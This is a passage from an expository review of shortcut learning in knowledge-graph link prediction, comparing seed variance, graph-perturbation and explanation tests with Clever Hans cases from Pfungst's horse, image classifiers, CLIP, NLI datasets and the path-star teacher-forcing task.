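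Retraining also changes a model's answers by chance. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained seven models on three datasets, five times each, changing only the random seeds, which determine such things as the starting vectors and the order of the training triples. The standard deviation of MRR was 0.003 or less in 16 of the 20 combinations they report. But for most combinations, two runs disagreed on the top-ranked entity for roughly 40% of queries. Two runs of RotatE on FB15k-237 shared only 4.3 of their top ten entities on average, although the model's MRR had a standard deviation of 0.001.

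Measuring the effect of deleting a suspected relation takes several training runs with the relation and several without it, all on the same hardware. If a researcher retrains RotatE only once without the relation and many of its top answers change, a new seed alone might have changed as many. Méroué and colleagues found that even switching to a different type of graphics processor had an effect of similar size.

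The measure behind the 40% figure counts wrong answers as well as right ones, so correct predictions may be steadier than that figure suggests. MRR can also vary. RotatE's MRR on WN18RR had a standard deviation of 0.039, which is large enough to mask the effect of a moderate leak or be mistaken for it.

### Scrambled graphs that work almost as well

A widely applied version of the test comes from two neighbouring tasks, question answering and product recommendation, in which a model reads a knowledge graph as background information. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained four such models on the original graphs, froze them and then altered every edge. They did this in five ways:

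- *Relation swapping* exchanges the relation names of randomly chosen pairs of edges.
- *Relation replacement* gives each edge the relation that a separate scoring model considers least plausible for its two entities.
- *Edge rewiring* moves the tail of each edge to an entity that was not a neighbour of the head.
- *Edge deletion* removes all but ten edges in the whole graph.
- *Learned replacement* uses reinforcement learning to choose implausible relations that keep the model's performance high.

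The table shows results for three of the models. MHGRN answers multiple-choice questions, and its scores are accuracy in percent on the CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA datasets. KGCN and RippleNet recommend music from Last.FM, and their scores are AUC in percent. The first row is for models trained without any graph.

| Graph at test time | MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | MHGRN, OpenBookQA | KGCN, Last.FM | RippleNet, Last.FM |
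|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (separate model) | 53.4 | 62.0 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Original | 57.2 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 67.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Relations replaced | 52.2 | 67.6 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Edges rewired | 52.2 | 67.0 | 56.0 | 53.7 |
| Edges deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 | 51.0 | 46.0 |
| Learned replacement | 55.5 | 67.7 | 56.0 | 56.3 |

On OpenBookQA, MHGRN did nearly as well with ten edges as with the full graph. With the full graph, it scored six points higher than the model without a graph, which scored 62.0. But when Raman and colleagues replaced MHGRN's summary of the graph with zeros, it still scored 66.4. Most of the six-point gain therefore can't come from information in the graph at test time. It may come from some effect that the graph component had on training.

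The recommenders used the graph but not its relation names. Shuffling the names left RippleNet's AUC at 56.2, while pointing the edges to the wrong entities lowered it to 53.7. KGCN depended on having some neighbours, but hardly on which ones. Rewiring the edges barely changed its AUC, which was 55.9 even with random neighbours for every entity.

With almost no edges left, RippleNet scored 46.0, which is worse than guessing and nearly five points below the model trained without a graph. Losing the graph's information should not have lowered RippleNet's score below that model's. The extra drop came from an input unlike anything in training, and a researcher without the no-graph model for comparison would have attributed it to missing evidence.

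On CommonsenseQA, each of the four simple alterations removed the graph's whole contribution to performance, so Raman and colleagues' conclusion that altering the graph extensively has little to no effect is too strong for this dataset. Learned replacement kept a little over half of the contribution, but this result is harder to interpret because the procedure rewarded relations that preserved performance. It could therefore have found relation names that happen to push the model towards right answers.

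CommonsenseQA may also be a special case. Its makers built the questions from ConceptNet, the same graph that the model reads, so the edges behind a question may still be in the graph and help the model answer it. Deleting only those edges would test this. The experiment altered every edge at once, which can show that a model ignores relation names in general but can't identify a single relation that leaks the answer. In link prediction, the facts to be predicted are also part of the graph, so scores may not hold up under the same changes as they did here.

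### Testing one capability at a time

Testing embedding models with carefully chosen queries takes less work than changing the graph. Ben Rim, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Testing of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*, borrowed this idea from software engineering, where testers give a program inputs designed to check one function. They trained six models on FB15k-237 and tested them on ten symmetric relations, such as spouse and sibling, and on a sample of asymmetric ones.

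| Test | What the training set contains | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | the triple itself | recall it |
| One direction unseen | the reversed triple only | reverse it |
| Both directions unseen | neither triple | infer the fact from other evidence |
| Asymmetry | a triple with an asymmetric relation | avoid predicting its reverse |

The overall test scores did not show how differently the six models handled symmetric facts. ComplEx ranked fifth on the ordinary test set but first on symmetric facts with neither direction in the training data. Two newer models, LineaRE and HAKE, scored about the same on the ordinary test set, but LineaRE was far better at recalling and reversing training triples, while HAKE was better when there was no training triple to reverse. RotatE did very well on memorization but not on the other two symmetry tests.

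Comparing the two middle tests in the table is a kind of perturbation without retraining. Both tests use the same relations, and the main difference is whether the reversed triple was available in training. A model that does much better when it was available is probably reversing. However, the queries with both directions unseen come from FB15k-237's validation and test sets, where the exclusion rule removes every pair with any direct link in training. Some of the difference may therefore come from links other than the reverse.

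The asymmetry test shows how a behavioural test can mislead. Ben Rim and colleagues report that all six models passed by ranking the wrong reversed answer low. But DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score, so it can't have passed by recognising the relation's direction. It was also the worst model on the symmetry tests. It probably passed because it often ranks training facts low in either direction, and a low rank counts as success on this test. Checking that a model ranks the original triple high before testing the reverse would have exposed this.

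Another experiment tested whether models know what type of entity a relation requires, such as a person or a place. When any entity of the right type counted as correct, the models that could be tested had an MRR of about 0.6 or higher. Finding the particular entity was much harder, especially when the answer was a person, probably because people make up 34% of the entities. A model can therefore look competent by ranking entities of the right type near the top, although knowing the type is only a small part of knowing the fact.

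### Finding a relation to suspect

The procedure requires choosing a suspect relation first, and a graph may have hundreds of relations. Similar names and overlapping entity pairs can help identify suspects, as can explanation methods, which look for the training triples behind a particular prediction.

Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, define a necessary explanation as the smallest set of training triples whose removal does the most harm to a prediction. If X is a set of triples, its effect is

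Ψ(X) = rank after removing X and retraining − rank before

A good explanation has few triples and a large Ψ, but these aims can conflict. If removing one triple moves the right answer from 1st to 16th place and removing two moves it to 31st, neither explanation is strictly better. Many earlier methods return only one triple, which is a handicap when relations are redundant.

Retraining the model for every candidate set of triples would take too long, so most methods estimate the effect. Kelpie uses a heuristic to pick likely triples and partial retraining to test them. Data Poisoning, which was designed as an attack, uses the gradient of the model's scoring function to find the triples that matter most. AnyBURL Explainer learns rules from the graph without using the model's internals.

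Wehner and colleagues' method, KGEPrisma, starts from the model's vectors. In one example, TransE correctly predicts that Treponemataceae is a kind of "bacteria family". KGEPrisma finds the 40 training triples with the most similar vectors and keeps the entity pairs that the predicted relation joins. It makes a false counterpart for each pair by replacing one of its entities with a random one, then lists the short chains of relations around all the pairs. It then fits a simple statistical model to find the chains that best separate true pairs from false ones.

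Here it found a chain of three member_meronym edges, which link a group to its members. Treponemataceae belongs to an order, the order belongs to the division Eubacteria, and Eubacteria also has "bacteria family" as a member. If member_meronym appeared more often in explanations of hypernym predictions than among the same entities' edges in general, it would be a reasonable candidate for the deletion test.

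A chain that distinguishes true pairs from false ones in the graph isn't necessarily what the model uses. To check, Wehner and colleagues chose 30 validation triples that a model had ranked first, removed the explanations for all 30 from the training set and retrained the model. If the model relied on those explanations, its score on the 30 triples should drop sharply. The table gives the resulting MRR, averaged over ten runs, for four combinations of model and dataset. Kinship is a small graph of family relationships in an Aboriginal Australian community, with many inverse relations. Of KGEPrisma's three variants, the table shows HSIC-Lasso.

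| Removed before retraining | TransE, FB15k-237 | DistMult, FB15k-237 | ConvE, WN18RR | TransE, Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Random path near the prediction | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| AnyBURL Explainer's choice | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Data Poisoning's choice | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Kelpie's choice | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| KGEPrisma's choice | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

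Every score would have been 1 before retraining, because the researchers selected triples that the model got exactly right. When they retrained ConvE on unchanged WN18RR data (the "Nothing" row), its score fell by 0.26. Part of that drop is the seed effect that Méroué and colleagues measured, made larger by selecting triples that the first run had predicted perfectly. Without the "Nothing" row, a useless explanation could have seemed to account for a quarter of the score.

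The random paths control less well for deletion itself. On FB15k-237, KGEPrisma's chains and the random paths are both limited to two edges, but an explanation includes every set of triples that fits the chosen chain. For DistMult's prediction that the actor Jesse Eisenberg's net worth is in US dollars, the explanation has six triples, three linking him to films and three giving the currency of each film's budget. Some of DistMult's fall to 0.00 may therefore come from deleting more edges. Lonardi and colleagues argue more generally that comparisons should account for length as well as effect. Removing all 30 explanations together adds another uncertainty, because a deletion meant for one prediction may worsen another.

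The TransE results on FB15k-237 show a cue that none of the methods could find. Most of the facts that TransE got exactly right linked an entity to itself. For example, Freebase lists Virginia Tech as a campus of Virginia Tech. Wehner and colleagues say the model simply has to remember such facts, but it may not need to remember each one separately. If the relation's vector is close to zero, **h** + **r** is close to **h**, and the query entity is always the top answer. The model learns this vector from all of the relation's triples together, so removing a few near one prediction would leave it almost unchanged. A test would have to remove the relation's self-links as a group.

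Of the three datasets, Kinship is the most relevant to finding leaking relations, because TransE relied on inverse relations there. Kelpie and Data Poisoning reliably found these inverses, and removing what they selected cut the MRR to 0.05. KGEPrisma ran 50 to 200 times faster than Kelpie on Kinship and was generally the strongest method on the other two datasets. But it often missed the inverses on Kinship, where even its best variant left an MRR of 0.51.

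A sensible-sounding explanation cannot replace these checks. MHGRN highlights the graph path it gave the most weight, and for one question that path recorded "print" as the antonym of "handwritten". In the scrambled graph, Raman and colleagues found the same two words joined by a relation meaning "does not desire". They had sampled only questions that the model answered correctly, so the relation's meaning may have contributed nothing to the answer, even though the model gave weight to the path.

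### Planting a relation

Nobody knows in advance whether a model depends on a real relation. Planting an artificial cue removes that uncertainty, because the researcher decides what the cue reveals and when to remove it.

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for methods that compare models' internal representations, plants shortcuts in graph data. The task is node classification, in which a model predicts a label for each node, such as the subject of a scientific paper. The researchers added a code for the correct label to the features of some nodes and a code for a random label to the rest. They trained GNNs on versions with different shares of correct codes, then tested them on data where every code was random but the true labels were unchanged.

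Accuracy generally fell sharply as the planted code became more reliable in training. It fell least on Cora, a citation network, probably because the models could easily fit its training labels without the code. So the harm a cue does can depend on how much a model needs it to fit the training labels. Replacing the codes with random ones is a better test than deleting them, because the input keeps the form the model saw in training.

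A planted leak can also test the detectors. On the user-ignore task in the rel-event database, *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* reports an F1 of 0.722 on clean data and 0.470 with 20 leaking columns. Removing the 23 columns flagged as suspicious didn't improve the score. On clean data, removing 17 wrongly flagged columns lowered F1 to 0.622, a drop almost as large as some leaks cause.

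No link prediction study appears to have used the name Clever Hans for an experiment that planted, perturbed or refactored a relation. The name is borrowed from other fields. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives classification and anomaly detection as examples of its use, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies it to models whose accuracy stays high because the validation and test data share the training data's spurious correlations. Link prediction researchers have described the same fault as leakage, redundancy or bias.

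Brière and colleagues came close to planting a relation when they compared training with and without artificial reversed copies of ShepherdKG's undirected edges. But those copies repeated existing facts, and reversing an undirected edge is a valid inference. A stricter test would add a meaningless relation between the two entities in, say, 90% of the "treats" facts in the training and validation sets. At test time, the researcher would use that relation to link drugs to random diseases. A model that ranked those diseases first would be relying on a cue with no medical content, and Kelpie or KGEPrisma should identify the planted relation as the reason. Varying the 90% would show how reliable a cue has to be before a model gives it more weight than the evidence about genes.

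## The same effect in vision and language models

Planting a misleading cue and checking whether the answers follow it is an old test, and the horse Clever Hans failed it. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to answer questions by tapping a forefoot, and in 1904 German newspapers printed arguments about whether he could think. Pfungst answered that question with experiments that closely resemble deleting and swapping edges in a graph.

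### How Pfungst tested the horse

Pfungst first tested Hans on questions to which nobody present knew the answer. Hans had to tap the number shown on a card that only he could see. He was right in 8% of 49 such trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He tapped 3 of 31 sums correctly, and 29 of 31 when they repeated the questions knowing the answers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so fatigue could not explain the wrong answers.

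To find out how the answer reached Hans, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials when the questioner was in view, but in only 6% of 35 trials when the questioner was certainly out of view. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort can't explain the difference. Deleting random control edges as well as the suspected ones similarly helps separate the effect of losing the suspected edges from the effect of deletion itself.

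Hans strained to see round the blinders, and in another 11 trials nobody could tell whether he had. Pfungst counted these separately. His earlier trials with smaller blinders show why this was necessary. Hans was right in 24% of the 25 trials where the questioner was certainly hidden and in 72% of the 39 doubtful ones. Anyone who counted the doubtful trials as hidden, as von Osten did, would have found Hans right more than half the time and concluded that he didn't need to see the questioner. A researcher who deletes a relation but leaves its reversed copies in the graph can make the same mistake.

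Pfungst noticed that questioners bent forward slightly after asking a question, which made Hans start tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly at the right count, which made him stop. Pfungst then gave these signals on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. About 25 more trials of this kind gave similar results. They are stronger evidence than the blinders, because a confused horse might tap any number, but only one following the signal would keep stopping at the number Pfungst had chosen.

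Trying new questioners had not exposed the cue, because those who got right answers from Hans were unknowingly making the same movements. He responded to about 40 people to some extent, though reliably to only a few. Testing him with a new questioner who knew the answer was like testing a model on a randomly held-out set, where the questions are different but contain the same leak.

### A tag on the horse pictures

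One of the best-known cases in computer vision also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the picture in one long vector and applies a linear rule to it. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

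The Fisher vector classifier and the network did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%. Average precision here measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures. Across all 20 classes, the Fisher vector classifier was about 12 points behind. The narrow gap on horses was at most a hint that something was wrong, since the two also scored about the same on chairs and sofas.

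The researchers found the fault with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a single prediction. It starts from the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs to each layer until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the score:

Σ R_p = f(**x**)

where R_p is the share of pixel p and f(**x**) is the score for picture **x**. Colouring each pixel by its share gives a heatmap. For horse pictures, the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap for some of them highlighted the lower left corner, where there was a line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the benchmark carried such a tag.

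Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it a horse, but the network's prediction didn't change. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Adding the tag is like pointing an approval edge at the wrong disease, and it rules out the possibility that editing the picture had merely disturbed the classifier.

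These edits show that the tag can decide an answer, but not how much of the 80.45% depended on it. Four fifths of the horse pictures have no tag. To see what the classifier used in those, the researchers grouped its heatmaps by similarity, which they call spectral relevance analysis. They found four strategies. Two relied on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The third used the horse and rider, and the fourth used hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings.

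The network also learned a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually added plain bands of blue sky, which the network learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps one by one, and noticed it only after grouping them.

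Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the network ignored the tag because it had already learned features for recognising animals from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and for sorrel (reddish-brown) horses. The Fisher vector classifier had only a small, uniform set of pictures to learn from. It also described each region of a picture separately, which made it easy to give weight to one corner.

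### Models trained without labels

A classifier can also inherit a shortcut from the foundation model it is built on. Many classifiers now start from such a model, which has learned general features from a large collection of images without labels for the classifier's task. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* examines what happens when those features depend on the wrong cue.

One experiment simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of infected patients were available. The researchers combined 2,597 older scans from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 scans from a collection on GitHub. COVID-19 appeared in 342 of the GitHub scans and in none of the older ones. The researchers passed all the scans through PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, and trained a simple classifier on the resulting features. Its accuracy on the test set,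 averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%.

The average hid a large difference between the two sources. The classifier got every older scan right, but its accuracy on the GitHub scans was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the GitHub scans without it. That is ten of only 25 test scans, so the 40% is a rough estimate. These false positives aren't surprising, because 62% of the GitHub scans in the training set were positive and none of the older ones were, so the classifier could get most answers right just by recognising the source.

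To find the cue, the researchers split the similarity between two scans into contributions from pairs of patches, one from each scan. PubMedCLIP represented pairs of positive scans as similar largely because both scans had text printed on them. This is consistent with the false alarms, although the classifier could also have recognised the GitHub collection by other features of its images.

An experiment with pictures of trucks tests the cause more directly. CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP derives, represented garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner of the pictures. When the researchers put the logo on every test picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other foundation models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, lost at most 0.3 percentage points, so the logo wasn't simply covering an important part of the picture.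 The researchers then removed the features that responded most to text from one early layer of CLIP. Accuracy rose back to 85.0% with the logo and was 85.2% on the original pictures.

The paper attributes these faults more to the training method than to the data. CLIP learned by matching pictures with their captions, and words printed in a picture make the matching easier. They would still help if CLIP were trained on more pictures of the same kind. In link prediction, by contrast, Rossi and colleagues blamed the data, because models of very different designs relied on the same skewed answers.

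### Guessing the label from half the question

A classic demonstration in language research uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for about 67% of SNLI, a widely used dataset, whereas guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time.

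The cues exist only because of how people wrote the dataset's sentences. A writer asked to contradict a description can often just add a negation, so words such as "nobody" became signs of contradiction.

This test removes the evidence that the task requires and measures how much of the score remains, whereas deleting a suspected edge removes the possible shortcut. Ranking professions by popularity, without looking at the person, is the same kind of test. A high score shows that the cue is available, but it takes another experiment to find out whether a model that reads both sentences relies on it.

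### A path-finding task with the answer partly shown

The case closest to link prediction concerns how language models are trained. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or, here, the number of a node in a graph. In training, the usual method is teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token of the answer from the question and all the correct tokens before it. If p is the question and r₁, r₂, … are the tokens of the answer, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make

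Σᵢ log P_θ(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

as large as possible on average. When the model is in use, the correct tokens aren't available, so it continues from the ones it has already produced.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that the correct tokens can give away the rest of the answer. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central node. The model receives the edges in random order, along with the central node and the node at the end of one arm, and must write out the path between those two nodes.

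Suppose a graph has two arms, 7 → 12 → 40 → 3 and 7 → 25 → 8 → 61, and the goal is 61. The correct path is 7, 25, 8, 61. Node 7 has two outgoing edges, so choosing 25 over 12 requires working out which arm ends at 61. This is easiest to do backwards from the goal, because only one edge leads into each node. But once training has shown the model 7 and 25, predicting the next token takes no planning, because the only edge leaving 25 goes to 8. The model can look up each later node in the same way without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this look-up the Clever Hans cheat.

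The look-up also makes the first choice harder to learn. If the model had to work out the whole path, the later nodes would help it learn to trace the arm backwards one step at a time. Once it can copy them, it has only the first node from which to learn the whole procedure. An error at any step will usually produce the wrong first node, so the model gets no credit for having most of the steps right. With 10 possible operations at each of five steps, it would have to find the one correct combination among 100,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove more generally that the search grows exponentially with the number of steps, under assumptions that include a learner with only this all-or-nothing signal.

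The researchers trained three kinds of model on up to 200,000 graphs: a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 (a language model from 2019) and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs but new node numbers. Even after fitting the training set perfectly, all the models found the right path among d arms only about 1/d of the time, roughly the same as picking an arm at random. The models presumably fitted the first nodes in the training set by memorising them.

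To check that the models were using the look-up, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them the first node of a randomly chosen arm. The models then followed that arm to its end nearly 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was graphs with many arms, where training was difficult.

This failure differs from the better-known problem that errors accumulate when a model generates text one token at a time. If a model gets each token wrong with a probability of 1%, an answer of 200 tokens will contain a mistake about 87% of the time. Those errors arise when the model is in use, and software that checks the answer and backtracks might correct them. On the star graph, the model fails at the first step because it never learned during training how to choose the first node. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the two problems, since a model that gets the first node wrong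 must continue from its own mistake.

### Removing the shown answer

In one of the two remedies they tried, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This usually made the task so hard that the models couldn't fit even the training data. But they learned to solve it on some of the easier graphs, and GPT-2 learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it was working backwards.

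The other remedy was to have the model write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre. This worked much better, and even models with no pretraining solved the task. The model still sees the correct previous node in training and still looks up a neighbouring node. That look-up is a shortcut when the model writes the path forwards, but in reverse it is the right method for every step, including the first.

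Later papers are more cautious about the explanation. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats it as a hypothesis and notes that the task was designed so that the look-up is enough for every later node. It accepts the placeholder results as further evidence against teacher forcing, although the remedy did not work consistently. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that models of this type can represent a solution, and examines whether they can learn one under teacher forcing. Its subtitle, *When More Supervision is Less and How to Make More More*, attributes the failure to the training signal.

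The experiments give little evidence about whether current language models, which are far larger than GPT-2, can find a path through a graph. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model could avoid the problem by learning to write out its working before giving the first node. They also speculate that teacher forcing leads models to write dull stories, because a novel's resolution is easy to predict from the backstory, but they acknowledge that this would be hard to test.

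### A false correlation or a true fact

The tag in PASCAL VOC is unrelated to horses, and it would not have correlated with them if the photographer had worked differently. A reversed triple in FB15k contains the fact the model has to predict. The node shown in the path-finding task and the edge leading from it are also correct.

Hans's cue is more like the reversed triple than the tag. The questioner's head movement had nothing to do with arithmetic, but it came at the right number because the questioner knew the answer. Hans could therefore answer a question only if someone present knew the answer. Likewise, a model that copies inverse relations can supply a fact only if the graph already contains it in another form.

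Some visual cues are harder to classify as shortcuts. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Most boats are on water, so this cue would work in other collections, much as a person's place of birth is a reasonable guess for their place of death. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on whether anyone needs to find boats on land.

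### Whether validation shares the cue

The tag was in both the training and test pictures, so researchers couldn't detect the shortcut from the test score. PASCAL VOC is like FB15k in this respect. But photographs from another source would probably lack the tag, while another random sample of Freebase would still contain facts stored in both directions, so exposing the inverse shortcut requires queries about facts that are missing in both directions.

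The X-ray case shows that dividing an existing test set is sometimes enough to expose a shortcut. The researchers discovered the classifier's 40% false-alarm rate when they separated the scans by source. Scoring FB15k's redundant test triples separately from the rest has a similar effect, but it requires first knowing which triples are redundant.

In the path-finding task, the cue is present during validation only if the researcher also shows the model the correct previous tokens then. In a graph with five arms of four nodes each, a model that guesses the first node and copies perfectly would get 80% of the nodes right on average if it saw the correct previous ones, because it would look up three of the four and guess the first correctly one time in five. If it had to produce the path by itself, it would get the path right only 20% of the time. A GNN's validation score similarly depends on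 whether the target edges are still in the input graph.

More training data wouldn't help in the path-finding task, because the correct tokens come with every example. A larger sample of Freebase wouldn't dilute the inverse pairs either. But a larger and more varied set of horse pictures would probably weaken the connection between horses and the tag.

### How easily the cue can be removed

A researcher can easily cut a tag out of a photograph, leave the horse intact, and immediately run the trained model on the edited picture. Deleting a triple, however, may also remove real evidence or leave a copy of the triple under another relation name, and an embedding model must be retrained after the deletion.

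Removing the shown tokens is harder still, because they are part of the training method. Replacing them with placeholders usually left the models unable to learn the task at all. Masking target edges in a GNN is much less drastic, because the model can still use the rest of the graph.

CLIP was surprisingly easy to repair. Removing a set of features that respond to text did not reduce its accuracy on trucks, because the cue had its own features in an early layer. An embedding model's vectors have no separate part for the cue that could be removed.

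### Whether a person can see it

A visible cue can go unnoticed for a long time. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that nobody detected the source tags for almost a decade, since people rarely look through a whole dataset. Pfungst writes that people who watched him work with Hans never saw the signals he gave unless they already knew about them.

Other cues in images are invisible in practice. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* describes a simple detector of factory defects that relied partly on very fine detail in the pictures' backgrounds. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out that detail, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. An inspector would have had no reason to expect worse results from the improved pictures.

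Relations in a knowledge graph have names, and most people would suspect without a heatmap that film/directed_by and director/film state the same fact. Checking names is harder when there are many relations, or when a merged database uses names such as "T" and "CtD" that mean little to an outsider. But a computer can compare the entity pairs of every two relations before anyone trains a model. FB15k's 1,345 relations require about 904,000 comparisons, which is manageable. Nobody could have drawn up a similar list for PASCAL VOC, because photographs aren't already divided into possible cues.

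This advantage applies only to patterns that someone thinks to count. Comparing relations two at a time finds duplicates and inverses, but it would not have found the missing edges that NBFNet learned to use as a cue in FB15k-237. Betz and colleagues found that cue by investigating why the GNNs outscored a system whose rules they could read.
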